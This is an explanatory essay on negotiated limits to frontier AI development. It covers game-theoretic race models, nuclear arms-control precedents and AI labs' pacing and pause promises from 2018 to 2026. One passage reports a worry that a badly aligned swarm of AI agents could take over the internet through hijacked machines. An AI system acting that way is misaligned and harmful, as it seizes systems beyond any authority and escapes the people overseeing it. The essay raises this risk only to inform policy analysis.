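# Negotiated limits on frontier AI development and how they are received politically

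## What restraint agreements are and why rivals consider them

A restraint agreement is a commitment between rival companies or rival states to limit how fast or how far each develops frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. It may rest on a treaty, a law that holds every party to the same limit, or only a shared promise. The idea moved to the centre of AI politics in the summer of 2026. More than a thousand employees of the companies that build these models (the frontier labs) signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing the whole field at once.

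The signatories use "pacing" to mean slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. A pause would temporarily stop that growth. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the lab Anthropic, argued for pacing and said that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

### Four features

Restraint agreements differ in whom they bind, what they limit, how firmly they bind and who checks.

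The parties to a restraint agreement can be labs or states, and Amodei's plan involves both. Anthropic would first give outside assessors continuing, employee-like access to its systems. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and speed limits, and finally democratic governments would seek terms with authoritarian ones. The first step isn't an agreement by itself because it binds only one company, but it starts to look like one when a rival copies it. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same day to copy it.

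Restraint agreements can cap training compute (the amount of calculation that goes into a model), restrict the use of AI systems to build more capable ones (recursive self-improvement), hold back training runs that look dangerous, or delay releases. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asked for a law with a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Under this proposal, as reported in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a lab would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor, and the responsible agency could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version, during which it may still use the new model for safety and security research.

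On 30 November 2026, the two leading labs disagreed about how firm the limits should be. Amodei wants legislation that would let authorities block training or release. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes that developers work out standards together, with capability thresholds that no lab passes until it has demonstrated sufficient safeguards. Amodei relies on outside assessors (embedded evaluators) to check compliance. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI's proposal names no one to verify compliance and no consequence for a breach.

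Ordinary safety rules, unlike restraint agreements, limit how people use a product or what safeguards it must carry. A lab can obey every rule on deepfakes, child safety and content labels and still train a far more capable model next month. Release delays are a borderline case. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* excludes them from pacing because a lab that holds a model back for testing keeps building the next one. That is right about capability inside the lab, but a delay shared by all rivals reduces the reward for finishing first, so it makes sense to count it as the weakest kind of restraint.

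### The race as a game

In theory, the leading labs could slow down whenever they liked. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, list the obstacles to a joint slowdown: competition at home and abroad, the profit motive, and a White House that doesn't want to lose its edge over China. Axios (2026), in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, describes the problem using a term from game theory, the prisoner's dilemma.

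Two labs each choose to pace or to race. The first number in each cell is Lab A's overall payoff, and the second is Lab B's.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If lab A expects lab B to pace, A earns 4 by racing and 3 by pacing. If A expects B to race, A earns 1 by racing and 0 by pacing. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both race and earn 1 when they could each have earned 3 by pacing. This can happen even if neither lab is reckless or ill-informed. A promise to pace doesn't help on its own, because a lab that has made one still does better by racing.

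Suppose that a lab caught racing incurs a penalty F, and that inspectors catch it with probability q. Breaking the deal while the other side keeps it earns 4 − qF on average, so a lab keeps the deal when 3 ≥ 4 − qF, that is, when qF is at least 1. If inspectors catch half of all violations, F must be at least 2. If they catch one in ten, F must be at least 10, which is more than anything else at stake in the table and hard to believe as a threat. Weak verification (the ways in which parties check on each other) therefore requires heavy punishment, and paying a violator to return to negotiations lowers F. *To regulate or not* (2019) has a similar mechanism in a race among many teams, in which the others detect an unsafe developer with some probability and its product then earns nothing for that round.

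The problem changes if the lone racer gets 2 instead of 4, because rushing endangers the racer too. Against a rival that paces, pacing now earns 3 and racing earns 2, so mutual pacing holds without a penalty. Mutual racing also holds, however, since a lab that expects its rival to race still prefers 1 to 0. If A thinks that B will pace with probability p, pacing earns 3p and racing earns 2p + (1 − p), so pacing is better only when p is above one half. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Inspection still matters, mostly because it gives each lab confidence that its rival will pace. This version fits OpenAI's complaint of November 2026 that it makes safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards".

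In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that each choose a speed of development at every moment, from zero to full. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed fraction of full speed. Whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. When that risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium (a pattern of play in which neither firm can gain by changing only its own behavior). In a middle range of risk, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and when the risk is high, only pacing is.

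Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. Pacing becomes possible once the effective hazard of racing reaches a lower boundary of (1 − g)(α − β), the profit growth that the two firms forgo when they slow down together. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model care only about profit, so the result does not depend on altruism, but it does require the firms to see the danger correctly.

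Pacing also requires rivals to see what each other is developing. If a firm can hide a new model for a fixed time before deploying it, cheating gives it a lead of (1 − g) times that delay before its rival can respond, where g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full speed. If safety advances at half of full speed and the delay is six months, the lead is three months of full-speed work. In the middle range, pacing then holds only if the delay is short enough, and Fudenberg and Koh take this as an argument for embedded evaluators.

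The same three ranges appear in a game designed for laboratory experiments, where the danger falls only on the company that takes the risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two companies that always play safe earn 59 each. A company that always plays unsafe against a safe rival earns 121.6 if it survives, so mutual safety holds only when its chance of losing everything is at least about 51.5%. Mutual recklessness stays stable until that chance passes 92%. These percentages depend on the prize the designers chose and are not estimates for real labs, but the gap between them means that a race can persist at levels of danger where both companies would be far better off playing safe. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which uses a closely related game, suggests why players might not notice this. The unsafe move earns more in every round,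 and the possible loss comes only at the end.

Several public disputes about AI are at bottom disputes about which of these games describes the situation. The most obvious is over how much danger a racer faces. Amodei worried in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months a badly aligned swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet with a network of hijacked machines. Anyone who believes that will rate the lone racer's payoff as low. Mint's *‘Trump, Xi Too Consumed To Save The World From AI’* reported that President Trump called safety warnings a "sick conspiracy", and on that view the payoff stays high. Someone who sees little danger and large benefits might even rate mutual racing above mutual pacing, in which case there is no dilemma to solve and a restraint agreement makes both sides worse off.

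People also disagree about what a country would gain by winning the race. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities a country would lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a marginal advantage in models would become military domination. If the lead is narrow and brief, the 4 in the first table is too large.

The 0 may also be too small. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if they could not follow American work closely, for instance by distillation (training a model on the outputs of another). If American labs alone slowed down, Chinese labs would have less to copy, so the Americans would lose part of their lead but probably not all of it. The estimate relies on a calculation from relative computing power and on scarce evidence about distillation, so I would not put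 much weight on the exact months, but the direction of the argument seems sound to me.

Nobody has measured these payoffs, and they may differ between pairs of rivals. Two labs in San Francisco that both fear losing control could need only reassurance, while the United States and China could need penalties and inspectors.

### "Racing to the Precipice"

The two-player table leaves out the number of rivals and what they know about each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of an AI race built around these two factors. Each of n teams has a capability c, set by chance between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI, so cutting safety improves a team's chance of winning. The winner's project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends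 in disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, a team considers losing the race as bad as a disaster. A large μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues solve the model for three states of knowledge. With μ set to 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 |
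|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% |

Things get worse here with more teams and better with less enmity. The one exception to the effect of more teams is when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability. In that case only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more entrants.

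Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that a race is safest when no developer knows any developer's capability. Once everyone's capability is public, the leader's level of safety depends on how far ahead it is of the runner-up, and in a close race it takes almost no precautions. However, the last column shows that full disclosure is not always the worst case.

Armstrong and colleagues' result seems to contradict Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which openness about internal progress helps. The two models differ in what a team can do with the information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose a safety level once and can't revise it, so learning that a rival is close only gives them a reason to cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can watch each other and retaliate, so the same information lets them detect cheating. Their model is the relevant one for designing an agreement,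 provided that the parties can retaliate in time.

The older model has other limits, several of which Armstrong and colleagues list in a footnote. In it, every team feels the same enmity towards every other, knowledge is either perfect or absent, and the race has a single finish. The researchers mention that agreements could move teams away from the dangerous equilibrium, but no team in the model can make one, so the model is best read as an account of what happens without a deal.

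### Three audiences

A deal that works in game theory still needs support from people who value the outcomes differently. The three audiences that matter most are standpoints more than camps, and one person can hold several. Amodei, for example, warns of catastrophe, runs a company preparing to go public, and wants to keep advanced chips from China.

People concerned with safety judge a deal by whether it lowers the risk of catastrophe, but they disagree about how much restraint that takes. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would still object if a pause covered every relevant party. Mowshowitz supports most of the proposed rules but doubts they would constrain labs in practice, because a lab could game its risk reports and, he says,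 evaluators have not received the full employee-like access that the labs promised. Others go further and want a moratorium on superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. AI Safety Newsletter reported that an open letter calling for a moratorium, from the campaigning organisation the Future of Life Institute, had more than 50,000 signatories.

The commercial audience includes labs, chip sellers, investors, customers and developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They want to know how a deal would affect business and competition. Even the labs that favour pacing differ on the terms. Amodei sought relief from antitrust law so that competitors could coordinate, while Altman said the work need not wait for it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed independent auditors but insisted that a handful of entities must not control the frontier. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics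 who fear that government intervention would mainly protect incumbent firms and their profits.

Writing from outside the industry, Karpf (2026) asks in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should be policing itself at all. Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it. Sincere motives would not settle Karpf's question, because a leader can believe in a rule that also preserves its lead.

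Hawks judge a deal by its effect on national power, above all between the United States and China. Some reject any slowdown. Trump answered the labs that "whoever wins AI wins", according to the newsletter writer Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Others could accept a slowdown that keeps China behind. Amodei addressed them directly by combining paced AI development with export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment and measures against model theft and unauthorised distillation, as The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

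Export controls may reassure American hawks that a slowdown is safe, but they also give Chinese hawks grounds to think it is aimed at China. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper that Alberto quotes, described the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance.

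## How past arms control deals were sold, attacked and enforced

Governments have long made nuclear deals with rivals they distrust, and have had to defend those deals at home. In three of these deals, the United States made concessions to a state that had broken the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty or never joined it. The treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons. All other members promise not to build any, and they let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material.

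### North Korea, 1994

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. When IAEA inspectors visited in 1992, they found signs that it had separated more plutonium than it admitted. It refused a special inspection, and in March 1993 it announced it would leave the treaty. The Clinton administration considered bombing the reactor at Yongbyon before settling for the Agreed Framework, which the two governments signed in October 1994.

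North Korea agreed to freeze the reactor and its reprocessing plant, to stop building two larger reactors, and eventually to dismantle them all. The United States promised to arrange two light-water reactors, a type less suited to making bomb material, with a target date of 2003. Until the first one ran, North Korea would get 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year. IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon to watch the freeze, but North Korea did not have to account for its past plutonium production until construction of the new reactors was well advanced.

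Bob Dole, who led the Senate Republicans, said that anyone can get an agreement by giving enough away. Senator John McCain called the deal appeasement. Clinton's negotiators answered that it did not rest on trust and that the freeze went further than the treaty, which allows members to separate plutonium under inspection. They said the realistic alternatives were a war or a growing stock of plutonium.

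Republicans won Congress the following month. Money for the oil often came late, and the new reactors fell years behind schedule. The plutonium freeze held for eight years, but North Korea was secretly pursuing uranium enrichment. American officials confronted North Korea about this in October 2002, and the United States and its partners then stopped the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors, restarted the reactor, left the treaty and, in October 2006, tested a bomb.

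Critics point to the secret enrichment, and defenders point to the two large reactors that North Korea never finished. Both are right. Inspectors could verify what happened at Yongbyon, but the cheating took place elsewhere.

### India, 2005–2008

India never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so its nuclear tests did not violate it. But its first nuclear explosion, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and India tested again in 1998. In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh still announced that the United States would open civilian nuclear trade with India.

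India put 14 of its 22 reactors under permanent IAEA inspection, kept the other eight for military use, and promised to continue its self-imposed moratorium on nuclear tests and tighten its export controls. In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which exporting countries had formed in response to India's 1974 test, exempted India from its rules. This allowed India to buy reactors and uranium abroad while keeping all its nuclear weapons.

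Representative Edward Markey and many non-proliferation specialists objected that the deal rewarded India for staying outside the treaty, while countries that had given up the bomb got nothing extra. They also warned that imported fuel for civilian reactors would free India's scarce domestic uranium for weapons. The Bush administration replied that India was a democracy, had not spread its nuclear technology and would keep its weapons whatever the United States did, so having more of its reactors under inspection was a gain. The Senate approved the deal by 86 votes to 13.

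India has not tested a nuclear weapon since the deal, and it buys uranium from several countries. Its arsenal has kept growing, which the deal did nothing to prevent. Pakistan asked for the same exemption but failed to get it. It bought reactors from China, and it cited India's treatment when it blocked talks on a ban on producing bomb material. The critics' fear that the deal would set a precedent therefore had some basis, although no country left the treaty to copy India.

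### Iran, 2015

Iran, a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, had hidden an enrichment plant from inspectors, and from 2006 the UN Security Council demanded that it stop enriching uranium. The deal it reached in July 2015 with six powers and the European Union let it continue within limits. Iran cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,100. It also agreed that for 15 years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and hold no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. American officials estimated that these limits lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough material for one bomb from two or three months to at least a year. In exchange, Iran got relief from nuclear-related sanctions and access to tens of billions of dollars in frozen assets.

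Under the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, inspectors monitored declared nuclear sites continuously and could request access to other sites, with a process of up to 24 days for settling disputes. Enforcement relied on a "snapback" clause. If any participant reported a serious breach to the Security Council, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. The United States, Britain and France could each veto a resolution to keep them lifted, so Russia and China could not block the return of sanctions.

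Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, called the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran a historic mistake. Republicans in Congress said that it rewarded Iran for enrichment the Security Council had forbidden and that its main limits would expire. President Obama answered that the deal depended on verification and that rejecting it would probably lead to war.

The IAEA reported repeatedly that Iran was keeping to the main limits, apart from small excesses of heavy water. President Trump still withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and reimposed American sanctions. A year later Iran began to exceed the limits, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. That September, UN sanctions returned after Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback, although Russia and China refused to recognise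 it.

The snapback clause in the Iran nuclear deal was ingenious but one-sided. Iran faced a penalty for cheating and had no remedy when the United States stopped complying. When the United States tried to trigger the clause in 2020, most members of the UN Security Council said it could not, because it had left the deal.

Hawkish critics usually describe a different enforcement failure. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that the United States hesitates to call out violations because it wants to protect the arms control process, and keeps honouring agreements after its opponents have stopped. The deals with North Korea and Iran ended differently. In 2002 the United States acted on a North Korean violation and lost the plutonium freeze along with the rest of the agreement. In 2018 it left the Iran deal while inspectors were still reporting that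 Iran was complying.

### Hawks, doves and the price of approval

Bush, a hawk, won a large Senate majority for the India deal, while Clinton and Obama never submitted their deals for ratification as treaties. This fits the saying that only Nixon could go to China, meaning that a leader known for toughness can make peace without looking weak. But India was a friendly democracy, so the three cases are a poor test of that idea.

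Mattes and Weeks (2019), in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, found in a series of survey experiments that hawks are better placed at home than doves to begin a rapprochement. The political science site Good Authority describes an experiment of this kind about China, in which respondents judged a hawkish or dovish president who either kept to the status quo or made a peaceful gesture. They then learned whether China had responded with friendship or taken advantage, and gave their opinion again. Compared with the status quo, the gesture raised disapproval of a dovish president by 35 percentage points and of a hawkish one by 12.

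The 23-point difference is large, but the hawk also lost support by making the gesture. An imaginary gesture is also much simpler than an agreement with inspections and penalties, which opponents can attack clause by clause for months. An agreement also depends on the other country's response. In *Reacting to the Olive Branch*, Mattes and Weeks (2022) argue that hawks who make conciliatory gestures may face a disadvantage abroad that offsets their advantage at home, presumably because a rival finds it harder to believe them.

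A dove can still get a deal approved, but it costs more. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, make this argument with a formal model and four case studies. In the model, politicians weigh military strength against spending at home. Let m be the share of resources that their own state gives to its military and n the share that the rival gives. A politician then values the outcome at

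(1 − m) + g × m/(m + n).

The first term is what remains for civilian use. The second is the state's share of whatever the two rivals are contesting, weighted by the politician's hawkishness, g. A politician with a low enough g wants to cut the military even if the rival doesn't.

A strongly dovish president has trouble convincing the Senate that an arms treaty is safe. The president and a few defence specialists in Congress know whether the rival will keep its side, but the senator with the deciding vote does not. If a hawkish president proposes cuts, that senator can infer that they are safe, because a hawk would not want them otherwise. A strong dove would propose them either way, and so needs an endorsement from a specialist, usually a hawkish one, who can ask for something in return.

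In the model, a specialist's endorsement helps other senators judge a treaty's safety even when it was bought, because the specialist would demand more to support an unsafe treaty than a safe one, and the other senators can see what the specialist was given. The payment is usually military spending that the treaty doesn't restrict.

| Treaty | President | Senate result | What the president paid |
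|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | Nixon | 88–2 | Submarine and bomber programmes he wanted anyway |
| SALT II, 1979 | Carter | Withdrawn | A defence budget increase of about 4% |
| SORT, 2002 | George W. Bush | Unanimous | Almost nothing |
| New START, 2010 | Obama | 71–26 | $85 billion for nuclear modernisation |

All four treaties limited long-range nuclear forces. Carter had planned to raise defence spending by 3%. Senator Sam Nunn, whose lead other senators were likely to follow, wanted 4 to 5%. Carter had conceded most of the difference by the time the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, which ended any chance of ratification. Obama offered $80 billion, then added about $4 billion after the Republicans gained seats in the 2010 midterm elections. Obama had designed much of the package for Senator Jon Kyl, but Kyl withdrew his support anyway, and Obama had to find another Republican endorser.

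The comparison of New START with SORT is the most persuasive evidence, because their terms were similar and SORT had weaker verification. But relations with Russia worsened between the two treaties, and Kreps and colleagues concede that their model can't distinguish hawkish conviction from partisan hostility. Four cases can show that presidents make such payments, but not how large they usually are.

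Kreps and colleagues also expect polarisation to make treaties harder to ratify and to push Democratic presidents towards agreements that avoid a ratification vote. Obama's deal with Iran fits that prediction. Under a law Congress passed for the deal, opponents needed a veto-proof majority to block it, and they failed to get one. Obama avoided a ratification vote, but his successor could leave the deal without asking Congress.

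Political turnover can destroy agreements, but Jane Vaynman argues that uncertainty from leadership changes or unrest can also make arms control possible in the first place, according to the summary of her book in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026).

### Transparency against security

Approval at home would matter less if inspectors could prove that nobody was cheating. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states don't arrange this because inspectors with enough access to detect almost any violation would also see things that would help their own country win a war. Arming is expensive, so without that risk, two rivals should be able to agree to spend less and rely on inspections to catch cheating.

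In the model, one state might arm and the other watches it. Let λ be the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, τ the chance that monitoring reveals it if it hasn't yet succeeded, and k its cost. G is what new weapons would gain the cheater, compared with getting caught and punished. S is the value that the deal creates by avoiding an arms race or a war, and δ, slightly below 1, discounts the future. The state keeps the deal if

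δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

The left side is the reward that the cheater stands to lose, multiplied by the chance that the cheating is discovered, either through monitoring or because the finished weapons become known. The right side is the temptation to cheat. The condition sets a minimum level of monitoring, and τ must be higher when a fast programme or a decisive weapon increases the temptation.

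Too much inspection can also undermine a deal, because more access may reveal where the inspected state is weak. Beyond some point, the watching state would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the deal. Suppose deterring cheating takes a 60% chance of detection. If access becomes dangerous only at 80%, the two states can settle anywhere in between. If it becomes dangerous at 40%, no level of inspection satisfies both, even though both would prefer a deal to an arms race. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that the main results hold when both sides can arm.

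Iraq between the 1991 Gulf War and the 2003 invasion is their clearest case. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before the war, so outsiders could not trust what they saw from a distance. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Inspectors had reason to search Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide serious weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. The United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams.

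Captured recordings show Saddam and his officials discussing whether inspectors' requests would endanger the regime, and almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites that raised this concern. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the war would not have happened without this trade-off between proving disarmament and protecting the regime. The recordings support their account of Iraq's behaviour, but their claim about the war goes beyond the evidence because it assumes that proof of disarmament would have satisfied the US government, which also wanted Saddam gone.

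Some negotiators avoided the problem of verification by limiting weapons that were hard to hide. Between the world wars, the great powers capped large warships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could see it in the dockyard. They never agreed on limits for aircraft, because factories that made civilian planes could switch to bombers and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how few military supplies it had.

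Better-designed inspections can help too. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The 1987 treaty allowed much narrower access. At one Soviet factory, a sensor checked whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

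The Iran deal reflects the same compromise. It provided comprehensive monitoring at reactors and centrifuge plants but none at the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb, because access there could have revealed targets for an attack. Coe and Vaynman argue that critics who demanded perfect transparency wanted a deal Iran could not have safely accepted.

### Easy promises and good compliance

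A group of scholars whom critics call the managerial school found that states usually complied with international agreements in general, although punishment was rare, and that most breaches came from unclear wording, weak administration or changed circumstances. They took years of compliance as a sign that an agreement had worked.

*Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) replies with a story about a school board member who wants to cut the music budget. She counts the mistakes in concerts by two school orchestras, one of which has lost most of its rehearsals. She finds few in either and concludes that rehearsals are useless. She overlooks the possibility that the orchestra with fewer rehearsals switched to easier music.

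States sign treaties they expect to keep, so a high rate of compliance may only mean that the treaties require little. Downs and colleagues therefore measure a treaty's depth, which is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their example, two countries each start with tariffs of 100%. If both agree to cut tariffs by 5%, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to deter cheating. Larger cuts need longer punishments because the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from cooperating. Even a threat to retaliate forever supports a cut of only about 37%.

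Defenders of the managerial view can answer that punishment isn't the only deterrent. Abram and Antonia Chayes, leading proponents of the view, argued that a high chance of discovery makes cheating less attractive whatever the sanctions, and that retaliation can set off a cycle that does more damage than the original breach. Depth is also hard to measure, since nobody can observe what a state would have done without the treaty. Downs and colleagues admit that their measure is crude and can make cooperation look shallow in areas where little was possible.

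The nuclear deals give each side something. India has kept its promise not to test, but it had already stopped testing before the deal, so its record is weak evidence of the deal's effect. North Korea's freeze and Iran's limits were much stricter. North Korea cheated outside the area under inspection. Iran kept to its limits for as long as it was receiving the benefits. It faced both continuous inspection and a credible penalty, so its case can't show which mattered more.

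### What carries over to AI

Compliance with an AI agreement should be judged by the same standard of depth, meaning how much the agreement changes what a lab does. If a lab promises to test its models before release and was going to test them anyway, its perfect compliance is no evidence that it would honour a limit that required it to give something up.

The politics of winning approval would probably be similar for AI too. An American president who limits frontier AI may have to make concessions to hawks on issues the agreement does not cover, such as military AI or the export controls already in Amodei's plan. The Soviet Union and Russia appear not to have objected to the defence spending that Carter and Obama promised, but China may object to export controls aimed directly at its own industry.

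Kreps and colleagues warn that their argument suits arms control partly because few interest groups get involved. When an agreement affects whole industries, more groups lobby Congress, more of them want compensation, and the president has less information that Congress lacks. That description fits AI, with its labs, chip sellers, cloud companies and investors, much better than it fits missile treaties.

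Verification looks harder too. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons of similar impact, because warships are large and easy to tell apart from civilian vessels. AI falls between the two, since a large data centre is visible from space, but satellite images can't show whether the chips inside are training a dangerous model or serving ordinary customers. An inspector who could tell might also learn how the model works, which a lab would regard as a trade secret and a government as a military secret. One possible solution, suggested by the missile sensor of 1987, is a device that confirms one fact, such as the size of a training run, and reveals nothing else.

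Rivals could also restrict the civilian activity itself. Coe and Vaynman point out that the interwar powers might have been able to verify a ban on all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, though at great cost to their economies. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe the general dilemma: states want to curb a costly military competition without giving up a technology's valuable civilian uses. A cap on all very large training runs, whatever their purpose, would be easier to verify than a ban on military models, but it would also limit the medical and scientific work that makes AI worth developing.

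Another difference is the time available to respond to a violation. The limits on Iran were meant to leave about a year to detect and respond to a rush to build a bomb. Nobody has established how long the equivalent period would be for AI, and recursive self-improvement could make it much shorter. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state that could build a decisive weapon faster must be monitored more closely, but close monitoring endangers the state that accepts it.

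Unlike Iran and the United States, labs in the same country have a government above them that can enforce an agreement. A law can punish a company that cheats, and the company can't leave the agreement as Trump left the Iran deal, although a later Congress could repeal the law.

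## Company promises to slow or stop, 2018 to early 2026

AI companies began promising to slow or stop development years before any government asked them to. The earliest well-known promise is in the charter OpenAI published in April 2018, when it was still a non-profit.

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

OpenAI wrote that it feared a race in the last stages of work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI said it would stop competing and start assisting that project. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

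In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, this promise would remove one team and reduce the enmity between the others, and both changes usually make a disaster less likely. But the clause left OpenAI to judge which rivals shared its values, how close they were to success, and what assistance meant. Because the trigger was a forecast, a lab that wanted to keep going could find reasons to think its rival was further from success. A lab that considered itself the safest could also decide that no rival qualified.

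OpenAI has never publicly invoked the clause, though it arguably had an occasion to. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected AI systems as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. Someone who believed that forecast and trusted Anthropic to be careful could have argued that Anthropic met the condition, but OpenAI kept competing.

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from February 2023, still lists the clause and a cap on investors' returns as parts of a structure meant to give the company good incentives. OpenAI has since removed the cap, and it left the clause out of the principles it published in April 2026 (Euronews, 2026). Altman wrote that month that the way to resist the lure of AGI was to share the technology broadly "and for no one to have the ring". That view is coherent but close to the opposite of the charter's, in which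 one careful project would finish first with OpenAI's help.

### The six-month pause

In the same essay of February 2023, OpenAI suggested that the leading labs might at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power used to create new models. A month later, the Future of Life Institute replied that this point had come. In an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, it asked all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, so that labs and outside experts could write shared safety protocols. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days before the letter's date. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the leading AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Elon Musk.

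No lab announced a pause. Google said in May 2023 that it was already training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4, and Musk had incorporated a new AI company about two weeks before the letter came out. Altman complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where to pause, and added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. OpenAI may therefore have done much of what the signatories wanted without changing its plans, which would hardly count as restraint by Downs and colleagues' standard of depth.

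A lab that paused while its rivals continued would have had the worst outcome in a prisoner's dilemma. The signatories understood this, so they wanted a public and verifiable pause that included all key actors. But they didn't name anyone to verify it or give the labs a way to make their pauses conditional on one another. Their only threat was a call for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't act, and no government was preparing one.

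Critics opposed the proposal for different reasons. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and investor, called it a terrible idea. He argued that only governments could enforce it, and he did not want them halting technologies they didn't understand. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google who had chaired a US commission on AI and national security, opposed even a six-month delay because he thought it would simply benefit China.

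Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning of an AI catastrophe for two decades, refused to sign because the letter asked for too little. In TIME magazine he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with limits on computing power that governments would enforce by destroying rogue data centres if necessary. Even people less pessimistic than Yudkowsky could reasonably find the letter too weak, because it set a minimum length for the pause but no test that a lab had to pass before it resumed training. A group of researchers including Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender objected that the letter dwelt on imagined dangers and ignored harm that AI companies were already doing, for example to workers.

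### Coordinated pausing

A conditional pause deals with part of both the commercial complaint and Yudkowsky's. A lab stops only when it finds something dangerous, and it stays stopped until it has fixed the problem. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), worked out how several labs could do this together in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Their scheme has five steps:

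1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Each time a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. Other developers learn of the discovery and pause related work.
4. Researchers analyse the capability, and developers put adequate safeguards in place.
5. Developers resume only when they reach set safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ in what holds developers to the scheme.

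| Version | Who tests the models | Why developers pause |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each developer arranges its own tests | Public pressure |
| Joint agreement | Each developer arranges its own tests | They have promised each other to pause under set conditions |
| Shared auditor | One auditor tests every member's models | They have agreed to pause if any member's model fails |
| Law | Developers must test by law | The law requires them to pause |

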